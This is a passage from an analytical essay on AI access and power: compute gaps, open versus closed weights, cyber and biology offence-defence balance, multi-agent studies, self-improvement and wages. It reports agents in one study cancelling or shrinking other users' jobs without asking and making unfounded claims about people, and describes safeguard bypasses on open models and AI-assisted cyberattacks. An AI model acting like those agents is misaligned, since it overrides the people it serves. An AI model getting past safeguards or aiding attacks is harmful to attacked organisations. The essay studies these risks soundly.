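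The gap is sometimes less alarming than the raw ratio suggests. If the firm has 10,000 employees, it spends $200 on each, only ten times what the individual spends. Many personal tasks, such as planning a week's meals, also need so little compute that having 100,000 times as much wouldn't improve the result. The gap matters most where people compete with firms, for example in a lawsuit or in bidding for a house.

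An auction also measures value by what people will pay, which depends on how much money they have. A parent with $5 left until payday might care more about a question about a sick child than an advertiser cares about another thousand slogans, but the advertiser would outbid the parent. The free version would probably answer the parent's question. For poorer users, the size of the free allowance matters much more than the auction, and Zuckerberg doesn't say how large it will be.

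### Open weights as a way out

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who sits on Amazon's board, concluded from the June events that a company and a government had both shown they could cut people off from AI. He predicted in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (Ng, 2026) that businesses and countries would invest more in open models, which no one else can switch off. He is right that a user with open weights can keep a model even after its developer has retired it. Leaving aside whether publishing weights is safe, they give users control only if the model is good enough to use and cheap enough to run.

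The best open models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at about three months in October 2025. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its index of general ability, so the gap had not closed. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months for cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

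Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones on 3 December. For each open model, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as high on a common index. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. A lag measured this way grows each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November.

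A single index can overstate how capable a model is. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when the model first became available, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only Claude Opus 5.5 among the leading models. But it came 13th on a leaderboard based on more than 17,500 real sessions in which people used agents for long tasks, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), published on the Chinese technology site IT Home. A shopkeeper could reasonably accept either result if the model ordered her stock correctly, but someone competing with a firm that used the newest closed model might not.

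The hardware is a greater obstacle. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which are the model's weights. If a computer stores each one in *k* bits, the file takes up

2.8 trillion × *k* / 8 bytes.

That is 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits, or 1.4 terabytes if the user compresses the weights to 4 bits each and accepts some loss of quality. The RTX 5090, one of the best graphics cards for gamers, has 32 gigabytes of memory (Osman 2026, *The Desktop Frontier*), so she would need 44 of them to hold even the compressed file. At $2,500 each, just above the 2025 price given by Epoch AI, the cards would cost $110,000, not including the rest of the machine or its electricity.

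One person would use little of that machine's capacity. Kimi uses only about 104 billion of its parameters, or 3.7 percent, to produce each token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), but it needs all of them in memory because different tokens use different parameters. It is cheaper for thousands of people to share one large server. Moonshot charges $10 for a million tokens of output, so $20 buys two million if we ignore the smaller charge for input. Most people who choose a large open model will therefore rent it from a host.

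Renting an open model still gives users more control than renting a closed one. If several hosts offer the same model, a user can leave one that overcharges, and compare their answers if she suspects that one has tampered with it. But the host can still close her account, and it may well run on chips owned by one of the five big companies. The developer's influence also remains in the weights. Users are free to retrain an open model to remove a bias, but few shopkeepers would know how to, or even know that the bias was there.

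Smaller open models can run at home and are improving quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that one top gaming card could run models as good as the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, though it warned that the real lag might be longer because developers often tune small models to do well on tests. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) found that the best open models that would fit on the most expensive MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 on one index between May 2024 and May 2026, while the laptop's memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. On this evidence, a fairly wealthy person can own an agent that nobody else can switch off, if she accepts one that is perhaps a year behind the frontier.

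### Models that labs keep for themselves

Raschka compared open models with publicly available closed ones, and noted that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a lab used a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model 93 days behind the public frontier would be about six months behind the lab.

Selected customers can also get a model before the public does. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to some government and technology partners in April 2026 and released Fable 5, the first model of that class available to the public, in June. Goldman reported that Anthropic had at first considered such models too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding software vulnerabilities.

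Anthropic's caution was reasonable, since a lab shouldn't sell millions of people a tool that could help them break into computers until it has good safeguards. But a lab that keeps such a model for itself creates the danger Zuckerberg warned about, because outsiders have no comparable model with which to check the lab. A model too dangerous for customers may also be too dangerous to run inside the company, where it could help build its successor. Amodei's proposed waiting period would at least restrict that use. Whatever the lab's motive, a person directing an agent can choose only among the models that labs release, and whoever uses the stronger ones inside the labs will have an advantage over her.

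### Agents with a duty to the user

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar distinguish "agent advocates", which users control, from "platform agents", which belong to the companies that dominate search, shopping and communication or to those companies' challengers. They expect platform agents to increase surveillance and make it harder for people to leave a platform. To make agent advocates possible, they propose public access to compute and to capable models that platforms don't own, common standards that let agents work with different services, and rules to stop platforms from shutting out rival agents.

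A legislature could add a legal duty of loyalty like the one lawyers owe their clients. Lawyers may not take secret payments from the other side, they must keep confidences, and when they drop a client they generally have to give reasonable notice and hand over the client's papers. If the same duty applied to the shopkeeper's agent, the software firm could not secretly take a paint manufacturer's commission. A lab could openly refuse a request but could not pretend to help while giving a deliberately worse answer. A company that closed her account would have to give her the agent's memory in a form that a competitor could use.

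This duty would not have kept Fable 5 running, because a company's duty to its customers doesn't entitle it to disobey the government. It would also be hard to enforce, since the shopkeeper can't see what instructions the firm gave the agent. The law would have to require firms to keep records of those instructions and let auditors inspect them. Conflicts of interest would be common too. A law firm normally can't represent both sides in a lawsuit, but one lab's model might advise a landlord and his tenant, and thousands of other opposing pairs, on the same day. The lab would have to keep each side's information strictly separate and be equally loyal to both sides.

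Technical design could protect users without lawsuits. An agent's memory, instructions and permissions could sit in open software on the user's own phone or laptop, which would send each task to whichever model the user chose. This software needs far less hardware than a large model. The model's provider would still see the tasks and could still give poor answers, but it would not hold the records that make it hard to switch providers. A shopkeeper with this setup could have moved her agent to another company's model on the evening of 12 June.

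## Whether wide access makes people safer

If a shopkeeper can move her AI agent to any host that will run it, nobody can easily cut her off. The same is true of a criminal who uses the same model. Whether wide access makes people safer depends on how much each kind of user gains from it and how quickly everyone else can respond to an attack.

### The offence–defence balance

The offence–defence balance is whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more when both have it. It can differ from one threat to another, even with the same AI.

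In cybersecurity, a software maker can fix a flaw once and send the fix, called a patch, to every machine that runs the program. But owners install patches slowly, and attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what was wrong. Suppose owners patch half of the remaining machines every *h* days, and attackers need *t* days after the patch appears to build a working attack. The share of machines still exposed is then

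2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>.

If *h* is 10 days and *t* is 30, 12.5 percent of machines are exposed. If AI cuts the attackers' time to three days and owners don't get faster, the share rises to 81 percent. If AI also makes owners ten times faster, it falls back to 12.5 percent. An equal speed-up for both sides leaves the exposed share unchanged, so the danger is greatest while attackers have sped up and owners have not.

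Protecting people from a disease takes longer than patching software because a vaccine must go through design, trials, manufacture and delivery. AI can speed up the design much more than the other steps. Meanwhile, an outbreak that doubles every week grows from ten cases to about 80,000 in 13 weeks. Attackers face physical delays too, since they must obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work without being caught or infected. Whether AI favors attackers or defenders in biology therefore depends heavily on how much of the practical skill for this work it can supply.

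Zuckerberg bases his argument on cybersecurity. He says one person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, they would use it to harden every system. He thinks this will be "definitively true" once AI makes most of the world's code verifiably secure, meaning people can prove it lacks certain kinds of flaw. That is plausible in the long run, but a hospital scanner whose maker no longer updates it will stay vulnerable however good other software becomes.

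### The open-weights letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July 2026, technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft led the effort and that 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Meta also signed. At the time, some American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open models. Anthropic didn't sign, and on 27 July it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

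| The signatories' claim | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|
| Open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control | He agrees, though on competition only "for some use cases" |
| Attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models | Wide access may well help attackers more than defenders |
| Openness lets many researchers find faults and develop safeguards | Openness doesn't necessarily make safeguards easier to develop |
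| Closed models can fail unseen, and relying on a few creates single points of failure | He gives no direct answer, but wants mandatory tests for capable models of both kinds |
| Distillation is a legitimate technique, and the law should target only unlawful copying | He agrees that the law should be targeted, but wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation |
| Governments should not prohibit open weights | Anthropic has never advocated a ban |

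Defenders need good models, but not always the weights. A bank can rent a closed model to search its own software for flaws. Open weights matter most to a defender who might lose an account during an attack, as Fable 5's customers lost theirs in June. Zuckerberg gives the example of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, which used such models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident.

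The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair, but the comparison is only partly right. A programmer can read source code and see what it does, but a model's weights are billions of numbers whose effects researchers mostly have to discover by experiment. When volunteers fix a flaw in an open-source web server, everyone who installs the update is safer, whereas an attacker can keep using an old copy of a model after they fix its safeguards.

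Open weights also make misuse harder to detect. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, published in January 2025, Boaz Barak argued that detecting dangerous use matters more than refusing it, because an attacker has to get past a refusal only once but has to avoid detection on every request. If a monitor has a 1 percent chance of detecting each dangerous request, and the chances are independent, it has an 87 percent chance of detecting an attacker who makes 200 of them. Such monitoring isn't possible when attackers run the model on their own computers. This is a reason to prefer wide access through accounts rather than published weights, although monitoring accounts reduces every user's privacy.

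The signatories' argument about single points of failure is stronger. If most hospitals used one closed model and someone corrupted it, those hospitals could all get bad advice on the same day, and outsiders would find it hard to see why. Mandatory testing before release would not catch a change that the lab or an intruder made afterwards.

Amodei's main example of an advantage for attackers is biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants models tested for such risks before release. Testers of an open model would have to remove its safeguards first, because users can remove them too. They would also have to allow for future tools that make the model more capable, since nobody can recall the weights. Amodei accepts that testing would have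 to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

### What beginners could do in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps people with almost no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 participants access to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the work. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus standing in for a dangerous one.

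AI made no significant difference to the main result, the number of people who completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), although chance could explain that gap. They also tended to get further through each task before they failed. The researchers later combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

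The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show how to handle cells, which is hard to learn from text.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few in either group did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A real attack would be harder than the tasks, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials and participants never had to combine the steps into one project.

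The result is also dated, because participants mostly used models released about a year before Fable 5, and today's agents can do much more than answer questions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case. They studied beginners, so the trial did not measure how much AI would help a trained biologist who lacks one skill.

Even a modest effect could matter. Suppose a hundred people wanted to start an epidemic, and only a lack of laboratory skill stopped 95 of them. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely, there would be seven capable attackers instead of five. Two more burglars would hardly change crime figures, but two more people able to start an epidemic would be a serious increase if one attack could kill millions.

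Zuckerberg observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have, perhaps because there is little money in it. This is some evidence that few people want to make them. But few people had the skill then, so the record can't show how many would try if AI supplied the skill.

### Hacking skills in open models

AI can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself. Developers of open models have therefore tried to leave out the skills that hackers need. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese lab removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training before its open release. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 percent of tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material and 33.3 percent for its predecessor,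 Kimi K3.

The cuts therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, probably because hacking relies on general programming skills, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Attackers could also use DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 percent on the same test. One developer's caution does little to limit attackers when a rival's model is as good.

Kimi K3 itself had been some way behind the best closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed 17 of the attack's 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards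 didn't stop it. The network had no staff defending it, so the test shows a danger mainly to small and poorly defended organisations.

By September, open models had come much closer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could build complete attacks without human help. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. The researchers work at Anthropic, which sells a closed alternative, and they report that the same tricks failed against Claude models with safeguards. But Amazon's researchers had shown with Fable 5 in June that closed models can be tricked too.

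Mythos Preview could already build such attacks in April, which gave the organisations with early access to it a head start of about five months. Fasano and colleagues say that these organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The head start was within the four-to-seven-month lag that UK AISI had measured for an earlier open model.

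After a flaw is found, it still has to be fixed. *AI Agents Are Finding Patches Faster* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Google's researchers found monthly vulnerability disclosures had more than doubled, from 5,045 to 10,740 in August. Each disclosure lets owners protect themselves but also shows attackers where to look. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) concluded that AI was changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. If a hospital can install 50 patches a month and now needs to install 100, its backlog will grow by 600 in a year, even if every patch works perfectly.

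Some security specialists no longer expect patching to keep up. In *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*, Coker (2026) reports that Dick O'Brien of the security firm Symantec thinks organisations should assume attackers will exploit their flaws. A hospital following this advice might separate its patient records from its email system so that one successful attack cannot reach both.

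This evidence supports giving new hacking capabilities to defenders first and to everyone else later. Releasing them to everyone at once would give up the defenders' head start. Permanent restriction would leave out the shopkeeper, whose website no expert team will ever inspect, and Zuckerberg is right that wide access could help secure such small systems. Under a staged release, however, somebody has to decide who counts as a trusted defender, and those left out will be less safe until they get access.

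### Whether many agents check each other

Zuckerberg also expects agents with different users to keep one another in check. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examined a more ordinary question, whether such agents can share a limited resource. It tested five models in 77 scenarios. In some runs one agent served all the users, and in others each user had a separate agent that could message the others.

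The scenarios covered four settings. Researchers shared a computing budget, programmers shared a queue for adding code before a deadline, patients shared a full clinic calendar, and groups shared a food order or a booking. Separate agents produced worse results for the group in every setting. These are the scores for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings.

| Setting | What the score measures | One shared agent | Separate agents |
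|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Code queue | Value of code added in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, one person in each group made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. A shared agent honoured it about twice as often as separate agents did. The separate agents usually sent the request to whichever agent placed the order, but that agent often acted before reading it.

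When the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the proportion of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82 to 25 percent. Some models also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking. In more than half of the group order and booking runs with separate Claude agents, an agent made a claim about someone that it had no evidence for.

The shared agent had no interests of its own, and the researchers judged it by how well the whole group did. Real central operators may lack these advantages. The results therefore support Hayek's opponents only where the planner is impartial and people tell it what they need. The scenarios also don't test whether agents would stop another agent from hacking a bank, since nobody in them wanted to cause harm.

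Simple rules often closed the gap between separate agents and a shared one. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call, separate Opus 5 agents succeeded 95 percent of the time, more often than the shared agent without these instructions. Adding a lead agent helped with the computing budget, and forcing agents to read their messages before paying helped with group orders. So individuals could keep their own agents and still get good results if somebody set rules for the things they shared. The researchers caution that nobody may be able to set such rules when agents meet by chance.

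### Copies that fail alike

Many agents give much less protection if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose each of ten agents has a 20 percent chance of missing a fraud. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If they are copies of one model and all miss the same frauds, the chance is still 20 percent, no matter how many copies there are.

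*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows how similar agents can get in one another's way. In the experiment, 50 agents built on GPT models chose between two roads. After the researchers added a sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, nearly all the agents took one road. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on that road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Two other families of models shifted the same way but didn't all settle on one road.

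In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the people benefited from reasoning differently from the agents. Their journeys averaged 44 minutes, while the agents' averaged 80. A traffic jam is much less serious than a catastrophe, but the experiment shows that giving each person a separate agent doesn't guarantee independent judgements.

The variety of labs that Zuckerberg wants would help, but he and the open letter's signatories also defend distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The new model may pick up the other's weaknesses along with its skills. If many cheap models learn from the same two or three leading models, users could get much the same mistakes from dozens of brands.

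Barak gives a broader reason for confidence in competing systems, arguing that the harm a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea has more than 50 nuclear bombs and might have ruled the world if it had existed in its present form 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. Barak imagines the world's compute divided among attackers, defenders and people with neutral aims, and he thinks society can survive even a hostile superintelligence as long as the defenders have much more compute than the attackers. He adds that very large attacks may be disproportionately hard to carry out.

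The effect of a shared flaw on this calculation depends on whether it disables the defenders' systems or turns them against the defenders. Suppose defenders have 90 units of compute and attackers have 10. If a flaw shuts down half of the defenders' systems, they still lead by 45 to 10. But if it makes those systems work for the attackers, the defenders fall behind by 55 to 45. Barak says that safety depends on mechanisms to ensure that systems work towards their specified goals. His argument therefore depends on the defenders' models being reliable and varied as well as numerous.

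Barak also rejects Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. He expects well-behaved superintelligences to discover dangerous technologies first and give people time to prepare. In cybersecurity, a few months' warning can be enough to fix important systems, as Project Glasswing suggests. In biology, the warning would have to be long enough to make and distribute a vaccine, or people would need defences that work against many diseases, such as better ventilation.

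### When one system improves itself

A balance between many agents would also fail if one system became much more capable than the rest. Zuckerberg's example of a 100-fold gain in efficiency shows that he worries about this too. He thinks a lab will fall behind unless it lets its AI use a substantial amount of compute to improve itself, but he wants people to direct the "significant majority" of intelligence. People could have most of the compute and still direct only a small part of the intelligence.

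Let *f* be the share of the world's compute that runs a self-improving system, and suppose the system becomes *g* times as efficient as everyone else's. Its share of effective compute, which counts how much useful work the chips do, is then

*fg* / (*fg* + 1 − *f*).

If *f* is 5 percent and *g* is 100, the system has 84 percent of effective compute. Everyone else has only 16 percent, despite holding 95 percent of the chips. To have at least half of effective compute, they would have to keep *f* at or below 1/(1 + *g*), or just under 1 percent.

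Having several labs doesn't fully solve this problem. If five labs each used 1 percent of the world's compute in this way, each would have about 17 percent of the effective total, so none could outmatch the others combined. But people would still have only 16 percent between them, so they would rely on the labs' systems to restrain one another. The systems might not do that if they shared the same faults.

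The result changes if the gains spread. Suppose everyone else's compute becomes *u* times as efficient as it was. The self-improving system's share is then

*fg* / (*fg* + (1 − *f*)*u*).

If everyone gets the full gain, *u* is also 100, and the system's share falls back to 5 percent. If they get a tenth of the gain, *u* is 10, and the system's share is 34 percent. When *f* is 5 percent, people's share is at least half if the system is at most 19 times as efficient as they are.

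The faster the system improves, the sooner the gains must reach users. About 4.25 doublings in efficiency would offset a 19-fold lead. If efficiency doubled every three months, users could receive each improvement almost 13 months late and still keep half of the effective compute. If it doubled every week, they could wait only about a month. A limit on how long labs may keep improvements to themselves could therefore protect people more than a promise to give them most of the chips. Amodei's proposed waiting period would also help if it slowed the doublings.

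Effective compute is only a rough measure of power. A system with 100 times the effective compute cannot make a factory run 100 times as fast, and some problems take little compute to solve. The system could still have a decisive advantage in hacking or persuasion, where it could use the extra compute almost immediately.

Spreading the gains would help attackers too. In cybersecurity, the balance between attackers and defenders might stay the same if defenders could install patches faster to match. In biology, however, a vaccine maker with 100 times as much effective compute would still need time for trials and manufacturing. Labs could share the gains through monitored accounts and refuse to help with dangerous pathogens, but then people would again depend on those labs for access.

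## Whether people could still earn a living

Making compute a hundred times as efficient would also change what people's work is worth. A shopkeeper won't pay her assistant much more to answer emails than an AI agent would cost. Economists have modelled this competition, and their forecasts range from wages that rise forever to wages that collapse within a few years. Much of the difference comes from whether they assume machines can eventually do every part of every job.

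### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually divide jobs into tasks. A shop assistant, for example, unpacks deliveries, answers emails and calms angry customers. If software takes over the emails, her pay could go up or down. She and everyone else who used to answer emails now compete for the remaining tasks, which pushes pay down. But those tasks also become more valuable, because the shop can't sell its goods until someone unpacks them, however quickly it answers emails.

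Over the past two centuries the gain in value has mostly been larger, and wages have risen. Zuckerberg relies on this history, noting that 90 percent of people farmed before the industrial revolution. He expects AI to create new jobs too, such as running a one-person studio that designs custom furniture.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a reason why the pattern might not continue. They divide jobs into much smaller tasks, such as reading text or deciding whether to try again. On this view, a new job mostly recombines old tasks. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI, was a new job a few years ago, but people were already defining goals, writing them down and checking the results. Farm workers could move into factories and offices because machines couldn't yet do most of the work there. A machine that could do all the small tasks could do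 a new job as soon as somebody thought of it.

### Restrepo's ceiling on wages

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who has sat on an advisory council at Anthropic since May 2025, worked out what would happen to wages if machines could do everything. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, makes two assumptions. For every kind of work, some finite amount of compute can eventually replace a person, and the world's compute keeps growing without limit. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is then

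*L* + *Q* / *α*,

where *L* is the number of people doing it, *Q* is the compute assigned to it, and *α* is the compute needed to replace one person.

Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't. Producing food and energy is probably bottleneck work, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. He proves that AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, because output can't grow indefinitely if something essential depends on a fixed number of people. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

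Now let *A* be the output that one more unit of compute would produce, and let *c* be the compute needed to replace a particular worker at whichever of her tasks takes the most compute. In the long run her wage is at most

*A* × *c*.

A worker earns exactly this much if AI also does some of the same task. She earns less if the task is supplementary work that only people do, because such work is left to people only while they do it for less than the compute would cost.

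Wages therefore don't fall to zero, but they stop growing with the economy. If *H* is the compute needed to replace everybody's work and *Q* is now all the compute in the world, labour's share of income is at most

*H* / (*Q* + *H*),

which approaches zero as *Q* grows.

Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of the timing. He puts a human brain at 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second and all the world's computers at about 10<sup>21</sup>. On these estimates, eight billion brains have 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of all computers. Computers would catch up in 9 to 13 years if their total capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). If AI could do everything by then, labour would get at most half of all income, and five years later at most 0.2 percent. The brain estimates are very uncertain, and AI may need much more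 or much less compute than a brain for the same work. These uncertainties affect when labour's share would start to fall, but not how fast it would fall.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If wages fell below that level, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and go on producing what they produced before. But the result is about the total, so some workers could lose heavily while others gained. People in the zone would also have to outbid AI companies for land and energy. Restrepo accepts that this competition breaks the proof, although he expects AI to increase the supply of such resources. His starting point is also an economy with no compute at all, where workers might earn much less than they do today.

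### A model in which wages can keep rising

In Korinek and Suh's model, tasks differ in complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level, and that level rises each year. One unit of capital, which includes compute, does as much as one worker at any task it can do. Let *φ* be the share of tasks that machines can do and *k* the amount of capital per worker. A worker then earns more than a unit of capital as long as

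*k* > *φ* / (1 − *φ*).

If machines can do 90 percent of tasks, the economy needs more than 9 units of capital per worker to keep labour scarce, and at 99 percent it needs more than 99. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

One of their examples has 10 units of capital per worker and tasks that depend heavily on one another. The wage is 1 when machines can do none of the tasks. It rises to about 6.8 when they can do 82 percent, because so much capital makes the remaining human work very valuable. When they can do 91 percent, the wage is back to 1, while output per worker has risen to 11. Rising wages are therefore poor evidence that further automation will be harmless.

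The example also shows that Restrepo's guarantee may give workers little protection. Full automation leaves the wage at least as high as it was in an economy without machines, but 85 percent below its peak.

In the long run, wages depend on how many tasks remain too complex for machines. If there are always enough, wages can rise forever, and in one simulation they rise about as fast as they did in advanced countries over the past century. If no human task exceeds some maximum complexity, machines eventually do everything and wages collapse. Korinek and Suh simulate this happening over 20 years and over five. In the 20-year version, the economy ends up growing by 18 percent a year, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), but labour's share of income shrinks dramatically. In another simulation, AI automates many tasks at once but leaves some very hard ones, and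 wages collapse, then recover when investment catches up.

The tasks people can do seem more likely to have a maximum difficulty than to keep getting harder without end, because human brains have limited capacity. But people might insist on having a human do some work that a machine could do. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing.

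Restrepo doubts that people would insist on human workers for long. He imagines an AI doctor with vast resources and asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from it because it lacked "the human touch". Most wouldn't, since they want the child to get well. But people who go to a football match pay to watch human players, which no amount of compute can supply.

The outcome depends heavily on how much people would spend on such things. If this spending stayed at 10 percent of income, labour would get at least 10 percent however much compute there was, and wages would grow with the economy. If it kept shrinking as a share of income, Restrepo's conclusion would hold. Chess is a mixed precedent, because people still admire human players decades after machines surpassed them, but very few players make a living from it.

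### Zuckerberg's argument from finite compute

Zuckerberg expects the scarcity of compute to protect jobs. He writes that "there will always be a finite amount of compute", so using it for one purpose means giving up another. He argues that if AI can invent extremely valuable things, it will make more sense to use compute for invention than to automate existing jobs.

This is an example of comparative advantage, the principle that the economist David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. Suppose an hour of compute earns $200 designing new products, or could do five hours of the shop assistant's work instead. Using compute for her job would then cost $40 in lost earnings for each hour of her work it replaced. If she charges less than that, the shopkeeper should employ her, even if an agent would do her job better.

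More generally, let *p* be the price of an hour of compute and *c* the hours of compute needed to do one hour of her work. Her wage *w* can hardly exceed the cost of replacing her:

*w* ≤ *pc*.

This is Restrepo's ceiling in dollars. Invention helps her by keeping *p* high, but it doesn't stop *c* from falling. If better software lets an hour of compute do 50 hours of her work, the ceiling drops from $40 to $4, even if that hour would still bring in $200 when used to design products. Zuckerberg's argument therefore holds only if the cost of using compute to do her particular work stays high, and finite compute doesn't guarantee that.

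His argument is stronger for the transition. Restrepo finds that if compute is the main constraint, firms automate gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least compute, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but algorithms are the constraint, people can lose a task as soon as someone discovers how to automate it, and their pay can drop suddenly.

Compute does seem scarce at present. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the capacity to supply it. But scarce compute goes to whoever pays most, and that may not be an inventor. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as the number of developers using its coding assistant surged to four million a week. A coding assistant helps people invent things, but it also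 does work that firms used to pay programmers for. If a firm can save $75 by automating an hour of programming, it will outbid an inventor who expects to make $50 from the same compute.

The amount of compute will also be very large. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye 2026), published by Epoch AI, estimates how much work agents could do on the chips that manufacturers are likely to produce from 2025 through 2027. Running today's best models around the clock, those chips could support agents working as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Even if four-fifths of the agents worked on inventions, the rest would work as many hours as 28 million to 140 million people, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. Hours are only a rough measure, since agents often work faster than people but not always as well.

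Restrepo answers the argument from comparative advantage. Ricardo's principle doesn't require both countries to specialise. If one is large enough, it produces both goods and sets their relative price, and the small country has to accept that price. AI resembles a country that keeps growing while the human country stays the same size. Amodei similarly wrote in June 2026 that the pace of AI may overwhelm comparative advantage, and he sees "a decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss.

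### How fast the ceiling falls

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests falls about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

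The cost of achieving a given level of AI performance falls more slowly over time. Two years after AI first reaches that level, the cost is falling only 4.7-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates by other researchers that range from 3.23-fold a year on one mathematics test to as much as 1,000-fold a year at some levels.

Suppose the compute for AI to do an hour of the assistant's work would cost $40 today. If AI needs no new abilities to do that work, the ceiling on her wage would fall as follows.

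| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (average) | $3.08 | $0.24 | $0.02 |
| 4.7-fold (older levels of performance) | $8.51 | $1.81 | $0.39 |
| 3.23-fold (the slowest estimate) | $12.38 | $3.83 | $1.19 |

Even at the slowest rate, the ceiling would drop below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 within two years.

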